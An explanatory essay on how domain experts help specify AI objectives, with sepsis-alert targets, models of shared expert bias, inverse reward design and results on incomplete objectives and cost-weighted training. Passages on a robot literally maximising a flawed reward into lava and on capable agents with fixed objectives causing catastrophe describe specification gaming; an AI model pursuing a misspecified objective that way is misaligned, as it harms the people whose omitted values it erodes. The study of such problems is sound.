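# When expert co-design improves or misleads the objectives given to AI systems

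## What it means for experts to help set an AI system's objective

An AI system's objective is what the system maximises, minimises or predicts, in the exact form the machine uses. A hospital program may predict which patients will cost most next year. A hiring tool may predict a manager's rating, and a language model in training may earn points for answers that satisfy a grading sheet. Developers usually start with a less exact goal that people care about, such as fewer deaths from infection or better hires. Specification is the work of turning that goal into an objective by selecting data, setting constraints and deciding what will count as success.

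Developers often lack the knowledge to set an AI system's objective alone, so they turn to domain experts, people trained in the field where the system will run, such as doctors, recruiters or social workers. Some experts only comment on a finished product. In co-design, experts or other people whom the system will affect help make the design decisions. Developers ask doctors, for example, because doctors know things about sick patients that no database holds. But a doctor's rank, workplace and mistaken habits can also influence the objective.

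The practice has two origins. In the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of expert systems interviewed specialists and recorded their knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford, used several hundred such rules to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. Extracting the rules was slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the field, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. Scandinavian participatory design began in the same years with a dispute about power. Kristen Nygaard worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union so that its members could bargain over the computers arriving in their plants, and in the 1980s researchers in the UTOPIA project designed page-layout tools with Nordic graphic workers. Expert-system builders consulted specialists because their answers were likely to be right, while the Scandinavian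 researchers consulted workers because the systems would affect them. People who practice co-design today draw on both reasons, often without saying which one applies.

### From construct to model

Much of what people want a system to act on, such as need for care or job performance, is a construct: something they care about but cannot record directly. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, give a compact notation for what developers do about this. Y\* is the outcome of real interest, for example "having long COVID". It appears nowhere in the dataset. The dataset does hold recorded outcomes U = {U₁, …, Uₘ}, such as diagnosis codes or survey answers. Somebody chooses a function g and computes a proxy from them:

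Y = g(U)

Y is the target variable. The function g can simply pick one column, or it can combine several ("any of these four codes"). Developers then train a model f to predict Y from other recorded facts X, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) also divide the work into a measurement step and a prediction step. They point out that every predictive model for decision support contains a measurement step, even if nobody wrote it down. A team that trains on the most convenient column has in effect assumed that Y equals Y\*.

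To check f, developers hold back some cases, run the model on them and count how often it gets Y right. They have no such check for g, because Y\* is missing from the held-back cases too. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and Y = 1 for 100 of them. In one world exactly those 100 have the disease. In another world only 50 of them do, and 50 more sick patients sit among the other 900. The database is identical in both worlds, and so is any score a model could earn on it, including its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). Yet in the second world a flawless predictor of Y misses half of the sick. For a model that answers yes or no, the point fits in one line:

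P(f(X) ≠ Y\*) ≤ P(f(X) ≠ Y) + P(Y ≠ Y\*)

Held-back data give an estimate of the first term on the right. The second term depends only on g, and more data of the same kind will not reveal it. Construct validity concerns how small this second term is, or how well the target variable captures the construct.

Experts fill this gap. Guo and colleagues have people who know the field judge relevance (whether Y represents Y\*) and have machines measure performance (whether X predicts Y). Relevance and performance can conflict. Clinicians would like twelve hours' warning of sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection, but the signals that early are sparse, and a model that gives reliable warning three or six hours ahead may do more good. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw performance scores but no estimate of relevance drifted towards targets that were easy to predict. Teams also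 usually can't choose g freely. The fifteen data scientists whom Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* made do with data they already had. They weighed validity against simplicity, predictability, portability and cost, and sometimes switched targets when the first proved hard to predict.

Data can still expose a bad g. Developers can train a model on one proxy and test it on several others that experts consider reasonable, which *Ground(less) Truth* calls outcome cross-validation. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds an "impermissible" proxy, such as race or some outcome other than the intended one, because a model can do well on a reasonable proxy while also predicting something it should not. Both checks depend on someone judging which proxies are reasonable. If all the reasonable proxies share a flaw, they will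 agree with one another and the checks will miss it.

### Four targets for a sepsis alert

Sepsis is the body's dysregulated response to an infection and can lead to organ failure and death. Early treatment matters, so many hospitals run sepsis alerts, a form of clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient). *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* notes that no laboratory test confirms the diagnosis. Y\* therefore stays unobserved even after the patient has gone home. Whoever builds the alert has to choose a g from at least four candidates.

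The simplest training target is whether a doctor ordered antibiotics, and hospitals record every order to the minute. But a model trained on orders predicts what doctors do. It would flag patients whom the staff were about to treat anyway, including some who never needed the drug, and it would miss the kinds of patients doctors tend to overlook, whom the alert is meant to catch.

When a model's target is a doctor's diagnosis, the target depends on which doctor made it. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, gave five written cases to 94 physicians, most of them intensive care specialists. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one patient with suspected pneumonia, heart failure and shock, 34% chose septic shock and 30% chose "none of the above". The 45 physicians who felt strongly confident in applying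 the definitions agreed no better, at 0.28. Only about one in six of the physicians invited took part, and a written case gives less information than seeing the patient, though these cases did include the whole hospital course, which a doctor at the bedside never has. A model trained on such diagnoses would reproduce a mix of the habits of the doctors who happened to be on duty, though it might still score well. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a review of published models, found better average discrimination where the labels came from diagnosis codes. It attributes the gap to a different prediction task, since codes tend to reflect what clinicians confirmed later.

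A target built on formal criteria can still depend on what individual doctors order, even though such criteria are meant to remove the variation between doctors. Under Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016, a patient has sepsis if there is a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a score of organ failure. An alert built on this definition would flag patients whose records are about to meet those conditions. In practice, "suspected infection" means that a doctor gave antibiotics and took a culture. The version that *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* applies requires a culture within 24 hours of the antibiotics, or antibiotics within 72 hours of the culture. *Association of Postoperative Stress Hyperglycemia Ratio with Suspected Infection* describes the same kind of indicator as a sign of clinical suspicion,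 not a confirmed infection.

Committees also disagree, and they change their minds. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0% of them. A revised score, SOFA-2, came out in October 2025. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the old and new versions to the same 74,615 intensive care patients with suspected infection and found that 6.8% had sepsis only under the new score and 3.5% only under the old one. The new score also gives the maximum kidney points to anyone on dialysis or similar treatment, and the decision to start that treatment can differ between centres.

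That leaves death within 30 days, which depends on opinion about as little as anything in a hospital record. But a model trained on it would find the patients most likely to die, who are often not the ones faster treatment would save. Rhee, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality*, reviewed 568 patients at six US hospitals who had died there or left for hospice care. Of the 300 who had sepsis, 40% already had a condition on admission that qualified them for hospice, and the reviewers judged 88% of the 300 deaths unpreventable. Those ratings are clinicians' opinions too, but they would have to be badly wrong for death to be a good target. Treatment also distorts the record. A patient saved by antibiotics counts as a survivor, so the model would score similar patients as low-risk. Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention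 effect, and it makes the model underestimate risk most for high-risk people who respond best to treatment.

All four targets, then, contain traces of what clinicians did in the past, before anyone has invited an expert to a project meeting.

### Where experts come in

Experts can shape an objective at seven points. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Point of entry | What the experts decide | In a sepsis alert |
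|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | What the system is for | Whether to warn of sepsis or of kidney failure |
| Defining the target | The function g | Diagnosis codes or Sepsis-3 |
| Labelling cases | The value of Y for each patient | Reading charts and marking each one "sepsis" or "no sepsis" |
| Setting weights or rewards | How much each kind of result counts | One missed case counts as much as twenty false alarms |
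| Writing rubrics | What a good written answer contains | Points if a chatbot's advice mentions blood cultures |
| Imposing constraints | What the system must never do | No alerts for patients in hospice care |
| Reviewing results | Whether the output makes sense | Checking a month of silent alerts before launch |

Weights matter most where developers train a system to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, for grading a model's answers. Labels have the widest influence because developers use them as the ground truth, treating them as correct in training and testing even when they are wrong.

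A poorly chosen problem can undermine all the work that follows. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, imagine a system that adjusts a ventilator after heart surgery to reduce deaths within 90 days. Clinicians at the bedside could not tell from 90-day mortality whether a particular adjustment was good. Their checklist therefore covers whether a team can state the decision and its measure of success in one sentence, and whether it can judge that success within a clinically useful time. The checklist is a proposal reasoned from invented cases and still needs a trial. *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* (2024) reports on a real team of 22, ten of them from healthcare, looking for uses of intensive care data. It attributes the usual failure to data scientists proposing things users do not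 want and domain experts proposing things nobody can build. The team judged that a workshop that presented examples of AI capabilities alongside clinical needs produced better ideas than one that began from needs alone.

The Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child welfare tools and *Ground(less) Truth* recommends, is an easy way to examine the definition of the target. Experts imagine that a model predicts the target perfectly and say what would still worry them. If the target is antibiotic orders, any clinician can answer that the alert would predict what the staff were already going to do.

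### Three ways expert input goes wrong

A tacit error is a mistaken belief or habit that experts apply without stating it and pass on unexamined. In their 2016 survey paper, Rhee and colleagues cite telephone interviews from 2000 in which many physicians wrongly believed that sepsis requires fever or low blood pressure. If a doctor with that belief labels charts, they will label septic patients with a normal temperature and blood pressure as healthy, and the labels won't show why. This belief may have faded, since the 2016 survey found only one explanation that misread the definition.

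Status bias is the extra weight a view gets because of its holder's rank, profession or institution rather than its accuracy. In *High vasopressor doses are associated with decreased tissue oxygenation* (Rehn, Hölzl and colleagues, 2026), a study of intensive care patients in Heidelberg, two anaesthetists independently judged whether each patient had sepsis, and the head of the department decided when they disagreed. The head may well have been right every time, but any blind spot the head had would have affected the diagnosis in the difficult cases.

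Workflow artefacts are patterns in data that come from how people organise or record work rather than from the cases themselves. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 onset is timed from a culture or antibiotics. If a short-staffed night shift takes cultures two hours late, the recorded onset moves two hours later, and an alert that fired when the patient actually fell ill gets credit for two hours of early warning.

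### A test for a better objective

No one can score g against Y\*, so we need another standard. A workable one is that an objective is better specified if optimising it improves results that the consulted experts did not themselves produce or grade. Suppose a panel of doctors replaces diagnosis codes with its own chart labels, and the developers then score the new model against those labels. The model will look better almost automatically, because it was trained to match them. A fairer comparison would run both versions of the alert and count something outside the panel's control, such as deaths or days of organ failure.

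Death is a decent measure for comparing two versions of an alert, even though it makes a poor target. If two similar groups of patients each get one version, the unpreventable deaths should be about equal in both groups, and the remaining difference is the effect of the alert. When few of the deaths are preventable, a trial needs a great many patients. Outside graders cost less but provide weaker evidence, since doctors with the same training may share the panel's tacit errors. Independence is also a matter of degree, because a panel that picks the measure has some influence over the result even if it never grades a case.

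The test fails where people disagree about values. At one setting, the alert that Dutta and colleagues studied caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients to find each true case. A doctor who has seen a patient die of missed sepsis may think that worth the effort, while a nurse with a full ward may not, even if both accept every figure. More outcome data would help only with factual questions, such as how many minutes each false alarm takes. No measured result can settle the dispute, because people disagree about which results count as an improvement. They can still check whether the objective carries out the trade-off people agreed on, and who took part in agreeing to it.

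## Theory: which errors expert input can remove

Some disputes about an objective are factual, meaning that one option would serve people better and the experts only have to find out which. Even then, their ratings can go wrong through random error or through a mistake that the whole profession shares. Consulting more experts reduces the random error but not the shared mistake, and it can make the final choice worse.

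### Noise and shared bias

Write expert i's rating of option j as

rᵢⱼ = vⱼ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here vⱼ is the option's true value, bⱼ is a bias common to the profession, and eᵢⱼ is the expert's personal noise, with mean zero and variance σ². The options could be two target variables for a sepsis alert or two answers from a language model. If k experts rate independently and the developers average their ratings, the noise variance falls to σ²/k. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, because every expert's rating includes it.

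A bias that raises every option's score equally does not change their ranking. Graders who add two points to every answer still pick the best one, though they will pass too many answers if the developers use a fixed pass mark. Bias changes which option ranks first only when it differs between options by more than their true values do.

Suppose options A and B are truly worth 6 and 5, but all experts overrate B by 2, perhaps because they trained with it. Each rating has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. On average, then, experts rate A at 6 and B at 7. The gap between one expert's two ratings has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.83, so that expert prefers A with a probability of about 0.36. Averaging 16 experts cuts the standard deviation of the gap to 0.71, and the probability of choosing A drops to about 0.08. The larger panel is more reliably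 wrong. With a smaller bias, the same 16 experts would have been a good investment:

| How much all experts overrate B | One expert prefers A | The average of 16 prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Agreement among the experts isn't enough to determine which row they are in. Low agreement, such as researchers have measured among psychiatrists grading chatbot answers, suggests noise that averaging might reduce. But a panel with a strong shared bias would also show high agreement.

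Real experts usually share some of their errors and not others. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) covers this case with a correlation ρ between the biases of any two panel members. A panel of k then removes bias only as well as a smaller number of independent experts would:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Twelve evaluators whose similar training gives ρ = 0.9 count as only 1.1 independent evaluators. Averaging still reduces their independent noise to 0.29 of one member's, so the panel looks precise but remains almost as biased as a single expert. k_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, however large k is, a limit that *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the effect in ten language models that judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation of only 0.206, yet the ten supplied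 as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. By the formula, any number of similar judges would count as fewer than five independent ones.

The choice of experts therefore matters more than their number. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that when experts fall into clusters with unrelated errors, the best method is to average within each cluster and then combine the averages. With ρ = 0.9, doubling a panel of twelve doctors to 24 leaves it worth 1.1 experts. Six doctors and six nurses would be worth about 2.2 if the nurses' biases were unrelated to the doctors'. That is doubtful, since people who work on the same wards may pick up the same habits.

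Status bias also reduces a panel's effective size. If the head of department's rating carries half the weight and 15 colleagues share the other half, the result is as noisy as an equally weighted average of ratings from fewer than four people.

### Reading a stated reward as evidence

Experts who write a reward function can also leave out situations they never thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and she tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava. Her reward gives no useful guidance about lava, so a robot that simply maximises the reward may drive straight in.

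Their model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

The true weights are w\*, the weights Alice writes down are w̃, and M̃ is the environment she has in mind. For any route ξ, φ(ξ) counts features such as steps on grass. The expectation E runs over the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. In words, a designer is more likely to write a given reward the better it makes the robot behave, by the true standard, in the situations she is thinking of. The number β stands for her skill. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round to give a distribution over what she really wants:

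P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β · w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count that her reward produces in M̃, and Z(w\*) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. No route on Alice's maps crosses lava, so the lava count is always zero and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z. Her reward is good evidence about grass, but it leaves the robot's uncertainty about lava unchanged.

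Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample possible true rewards from this distribution and choose routes that did well under the worst of them. In simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The advantage held when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. A drawback of the cautious robot is that it avoids unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

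Co-design teams should therefore record which cases the experts had in mind. A specialist who weighs missed sepsis against false alarms while thinking of adult wards has told the developers little about newborns. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer state a separate reward for each environment, then combines them. The method assumes that, given the true reward, the stated rewards are independent of one another. Tacit errors break that assumption. A doctor who wrongly believes that sepsis always brings fever would write that belief into the rewards for all five wards in a hospital, and the method would count one mistake as five pieces of evidence.

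The original method has the same weakness, because it treats a designer's errors as independent slips. The paper that introduced it leaves systematic bias to future work, and notes that the inference can work well only if the set of rewards it considers includes something close to the true one. Someone must also choose β, and developers who set it by an expert's rank instead of a track record would build status bias into the formula.

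### Objectives that leave something out

Many systems lack this caution and maximise the objective they have. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when that objective omits something people value. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The objective includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps increasing the objective's value for as long as it can.

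If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher. A stronger theorem adds two conditions: moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Optimisation then eventually pushes total value below any given level.

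Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the four start at 3, 3, 6 and 6.

| Attributes in the objective | Where the four attributes end | Total value |
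|---|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | 3, 3, 6, 6 | 18 |
| Revenue and engagement | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue, engagement and diversity | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

An expert who points out that the objective ignores diversity raises the final total from 14.1 to 17.3, but people would still be worse off than with the 18 they would have had with the system switched off. If the two-attribute system takes equally from diversity and well-being, the total first rises from 18 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1. A short pilot would therefore make the system look successful.

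In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the proof but disputes what it establishes. The theorem predicts harm only if omitted attributes can fall low enough, and sometimes they can't. If all four attributes had started at 3, for a total of 12, maximising the two-attribute objective would have raised the total to 14.1 and left people better off. The theorem's condition also excludes any measure of value that limits how bad things can get, though incomplete objectives can do damage under those measures too. Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible world with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. When it holds, maximising the objective eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The example that starts at 18 meets this condition because no feasible world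 without well-being has a total above 17.3.

Actual Balance is easier to ask an expert about than compactness, the mathematical property behind the original theorem. Developers can ask a nurse whether any achievable gain on the listed measures would make up for patients' comfort falling as low as it can go. If the nurse correctly says no, comfort belongs in the objective or a constraint.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by updating the objective at each step to include the attributes on which one more unit of resource would do the most good. Each step then improves total value, provided the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates. In the example, revenue and engagement stop being the right choice once the four attributes level off at 5, so experts would have to stay involved after launch. Neth objects that people would have to measure every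 attribute and its importance, and that if they could do that, they would hardly need a simplified objective. A less demanding rule is to stop when things get worse. Experts would then only have to notice a decline, though harm can arrive late or have some other cause.

The result bears most directly on systems that act, including those whose reward functions clinicians have helped to write. A sepsis score does not move resources by itself, but a hospital does when it reorganises its staff around the score. The stakes would be higher with much more capable systems. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Experts supply such information slowly. A choice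 between two answers carries at most one bit, so 10,000 comparisons carry at most 10,000 bits.

### Putting experts' costs into training

Suppose the experts have left nothing out and can state exactly how bad each error is. A doctor might judge that missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers commonly build this ratio into the training loss, the penalty that a model learns to minimise, so that pneumonia cases count 99 times as much. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that this can make the results worse, even by the doctor's own standard. In their tests, training the model without the ratio and adjusting its predictions afterwards worked better.

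Their explanation separates learning from choosing. A model has to learn how probable pneumonia is, given an X-ray, and it also has to produce an output that suits the costs. Weighting gives the right incentive for the output. In a yes-or-no task, if the X-ray supports a probability q, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

For q = 0.1 this gives 0.92, and for q = 0.5 it gives 0.99. The difference between a 10% and a 50% chance of pneumonia matters greatly to a doctor, but it hardly changes the best output, so learning to detect it reduces the penalty only slightly. If only pneumonia counted, a model could answer "100%" for every patient and learn nothing. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help, because the penalty would keep its shape. The incentive to detect differences is stronger than normal at extreme probabilities, so weighting could conceivably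 suit tasks where the early learning is very easy.

Autor and colleagues tested this on 91,324 chest X-rays, emphasising one of four conditions at a time, with five training runs for each method. Adjusting afterwards cut the average weighted loss by 7.0% for pneumonia, 6.2% for a collapsed lung, 4.5% for an enlarged heart and 1.4% for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. On a standard test of recognising everyday images, it cut the loss by 27% when they emphasised cats and 15% when they emphasised maple trees. In every case except infiltration, the worst run with later adjustment beat the best run with weighted training.

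The effect on final decisions was smaller. A score for correct classifications, weighted by importance, rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and did not change for an enlarged heart or infiltration. Earlier work by three of the four researchers on a yes-or-no version of the pneumonia task had found only small effects, so a simple sepsis alert may lose little from weighted training. Developers still need the doctor's ratio, because unweighted training with no later adjustment did worse than weighted training for pneumonia.

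Other evidence gives little reason to prefer weighting during training. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* examined a related practice, rebalancing the data so that rare cases count for more. In logistic regression, rebalancing did not improve AUC and made the models badly overestimate risk. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tried several ways of training with a separate cost for each example and found a clear benefit on a synthetic dataset but no consistent benefit on real ones.

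For a yes-or-no decision, the later adjustment is just a threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, staff should act whenever the probability exceeds 1%. A doctor and a nurse who disagree about the ratio can try different thresholds on the same model without retraining it.

### What the models assume about experts

Each of these models has a fixed true standard, whether the value of an option, the weights in Alice's head, the total of four attributes or the severity of a miss. Where people disagree about values, no such standard exists, so the theory of noise gives no reason to think that the average of their ratings is a good compromise.

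The models also assume that experts can accurately supply the inputs the formulas require, such as a number for each option, a set of weights or a cost ratio. The mathematics does not show that a busy clinician can do this. The basic averaging model also assumes that people judge independently. On a real panel they talk, and junior members may move towards the head of department's view, so that one person's random error becomes an error the whole panel shares.

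Above all, no formula in this section gives the size of a bias that experts share. The outcome of the worked example depended on the experts overrating B by 2, a figure chosen for illustration. Finding out whether a profession's actual bias is half a point or two points requires results that the profession did not produce.

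## Experiments on what experts can state and how people choose targets

Early diagnostic programs that used Bayes' rule needed data on how common each disease was and how often each symptom appeared in people who had it, but hospitals held little of it in a usable form. In *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis*, Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues (1969) proposed using physicians' own estimates instead. If those estimates were accurate, developers would not have to survey hundreds of patients first.

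### Probabilities from doctors and from patients

Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), a group in Leeds that included the surgeon Tim de Dombal, tested this idea in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain Using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*. Their program chose among seven possible causes of sudden abdominal pain. For a patient with findings s₁ to sₙ, it rated each diagnosis d by

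P(d | s₁, …, sₙ) ∝ P(d) × P(s₁ | d) × … × P(sₙ | d)

The group ran two versions of the program on the same 472 patients, one using probabilities from the records of 600 earlier patients and the other using estimates from six clinicians. The program diagnosed more accurately than the unaided doctors when it used the patient records, but often did worse than they did when it used the clinicians' estimates, especially on the less common diseases. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999), a commentary on the project, Hasman reports that the loss of performance was significant and that the group concluded that large surveys were still necessary.

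Missing information about the patients can't explain the poor result, because the other version did well with the same findings and formula. Unless the six clinicians were unusually weak, doctors at the bedside were using knowledge that their stated probabilities did not capture. The formula also compounds errors in the same direction. If a clinician overstates by a factor of 1.5 how strongly each of ten findings favours appendicitis, the program's odds are about 58 times too high.

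Other researchers have also found that doctors estimate probabilities badly. *Generating pre-test probabilities*, a 2004 article, reviews studies of clinicians' diagnostic estimates and finds them mostly inaccurate. *Estimating disease likelihood*, an editorial from the same year, discusses a survey that used three written cases. Slightly more than half of the clinicians came within 20 percentage points of the reference value for angina and for stroke, and fewer than one in ten did so for deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Most guessed too high. The editorial objects that each reference value was an average within a range of observed frequencies, all of which would probably have led to the same treatment. That is a fair defence of the doctors, but it doesn't help a developer who puts their estimates into a formula.

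The Leeds doctors' knowledge did contribute to the successful version, through the list of findings the program asked about. According to Hasman, the researchers checked whether different clinicians recorded each finding the same way, dropped the findings that clinicians interpreted differently, and wrote exact definitions for the rest. Doctors who filled in the resulting form seemed to diagnose better even without the computer, probably because they collected more of the relevant facts.

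### Choosing variables and weighting them

The Leeds result suggests that experts should choose which factors to consider, and that data should be used to weight them. Psychologists had reached a similar view by studying experts' judgements directly.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist had seen a patient's scores on the eleven scales of a personality test and judged whether the patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements:

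judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + error

Here the x's are the patient's scores and the w's are the weights that best reproduce that psychologist's judgments. The weights were chosen without using the patients' actual diagnoses, but the formula usually predicted those diagnoses slightly better than the psychologist it imitated. This is because the formula is consistent, while a tired or distracted person gives different answers to similar cases. In the shared-bias model, the formula removes one expert's noise but keeps all of that expert's bias.

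In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) compared human judges and Goldberg-style formulas with scores that weighted every variable equally, and with scores whose weights were random but had the correct sign, positive or negative. The table gives each method's correlation with the outcome in two of his examples. In the second, a university committee rated applicants to a graduate programme, and the outcome was the faculty's ratings of the same students some years later.

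| Method | Psychotic or neurotic | Later ratings of students |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Formula imitating the judges | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Random weights, right direction | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did best with hundreds of psychiatric patients, but equal weights did best with the students, because about a hundred students were too few to fit weights reliably. The student example is somewhat unfair to the committee, because only the applicants it admitted received later ratings. These applicants had all impressed the committee, so its ratings of them could vary little and therefore predict little.

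A small calculation shows why crude weights can do so well. Suppose the best score for predicting some outcome is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the variables are on the same scale, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. Cruder scores then agree with the best one as follows.

| Cruder score | Correlation with the best score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.97 |
| Equal weights, plus a useless fourth variable | 0.91 |
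| Equal weights, with x₁ left out | 0.78 |
| Equal weights, with x₃ counted in the wrong direction | 0.65 |

An expert who gets the weights wrong by this much does almost no damage. Leaving out the main variable, or getting the sign of even a minor one wrong, does far more. Developers who combine several recorded outcomes into one target can therefore start with equal weights and use their time with experts to decide which outcomes to include.

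Dawes concluded that people are good at picking the right variables and bad at combining them. His evidence for the second claim is much stronger than for the first. In both examples, the judges and the formulas used the same variables, so neither tested whether experts choose variables well. It also took no special expertise to know whether some of the variables should raise or lower the prediction, since anyone would guess that good grades predict success. A proper test would have experts choose one set of variables and novices or an algorithm choose another, then compare how well each set predicts an outcome that none of them graded. The Leeds project comes closer, but its researchers discarded some of the items that clinicians used. Goldberg's outcome also has a weakness, because the "true" diagnosis was a clinician's opinion.

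### Experience, confidence and status

Some experts nevertheless have accurate intuitions that they can't easily explain. Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled firefighters and nurses, set out to find where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right. Hasman describes an emergency department where junior doctors were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses but right in fewer than 60% of cases.

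Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. When researchers asked them to go through particular cases in detail, they named a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A developer who had asked only for a list of warning signs might have missed these.

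Choosing an objective rarely meets the two conditions. A nurse who suspects an infection learns within a day or two whether she was right. If she also advises a software team to train on positive blood cultures rather than diagnosis codes, she may never find out whether that was a good choice, or she may hear two years later that the alert performed poorly, which could have many causes. Developers have good grounds to trust her about which babies look ill. Her opinion about the target may still be worth having, but her bedside experience doesn't show that it is accurate.

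Developers who can't check an expert's record may rely on titles, years of service and reputation. Burgman and colleagues (2011) tested these signs in *Expert Status and Performance*. They asked groups of specialists in fields such as biosecurity and ecology to each predict how well they and their colleagues would do on a set of questions. The specialists then estimated quantities from their own field, which the researchers could check against the correct answers.

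The specialists largely agreed on who the best experts were, and they rated colleagues with more experience and stronger qualifications higher. But these ratings poorly predicted who answered accurately. Burgman and colleagues recommend consulting broadly defined groups of experts, using structured questions and giving feedback.

This is strong evidence against giving a head of department's opinion extra weight because of their rank. It does not show that training is useless, since the study only compared more respected specialists with less respected ones. The questions also had correct answers, unlike the question of how many false alarms a nurse should tolerate. Where correct answers exist, a developer can easily copy the method. Before a panel sets a target for sepsis, each member could estimate 20 figures that the hospital can look up, such as the share of septic patients who arrive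 without a fever. The developers would then have a better reason than rank to give one member's opinion more weight than another's.

### Ranking rules learned from data

For *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm on a large set of intensive care records and extracted 126 rules for predicting death in hospital. Each rule defined a group of patients by a few measurements, such as those above a certain age with low blood pressure. Fifteen clinicians then judged how the risk of death in each group compared with the risk among all patients, which is easier than giving a probability.

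The researchers ranked the 126 groups once by the clinicians' assessments and once by how many patients had died, then compared the two rankings. The clinicians agreed with the data in most cases. In the groups where the rankings differed most, the researchers found a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that distorted the apparent risk. A confounder can make a danger sign look harmless if, for example, staff start treatment unusually early in every patient who has that sign.

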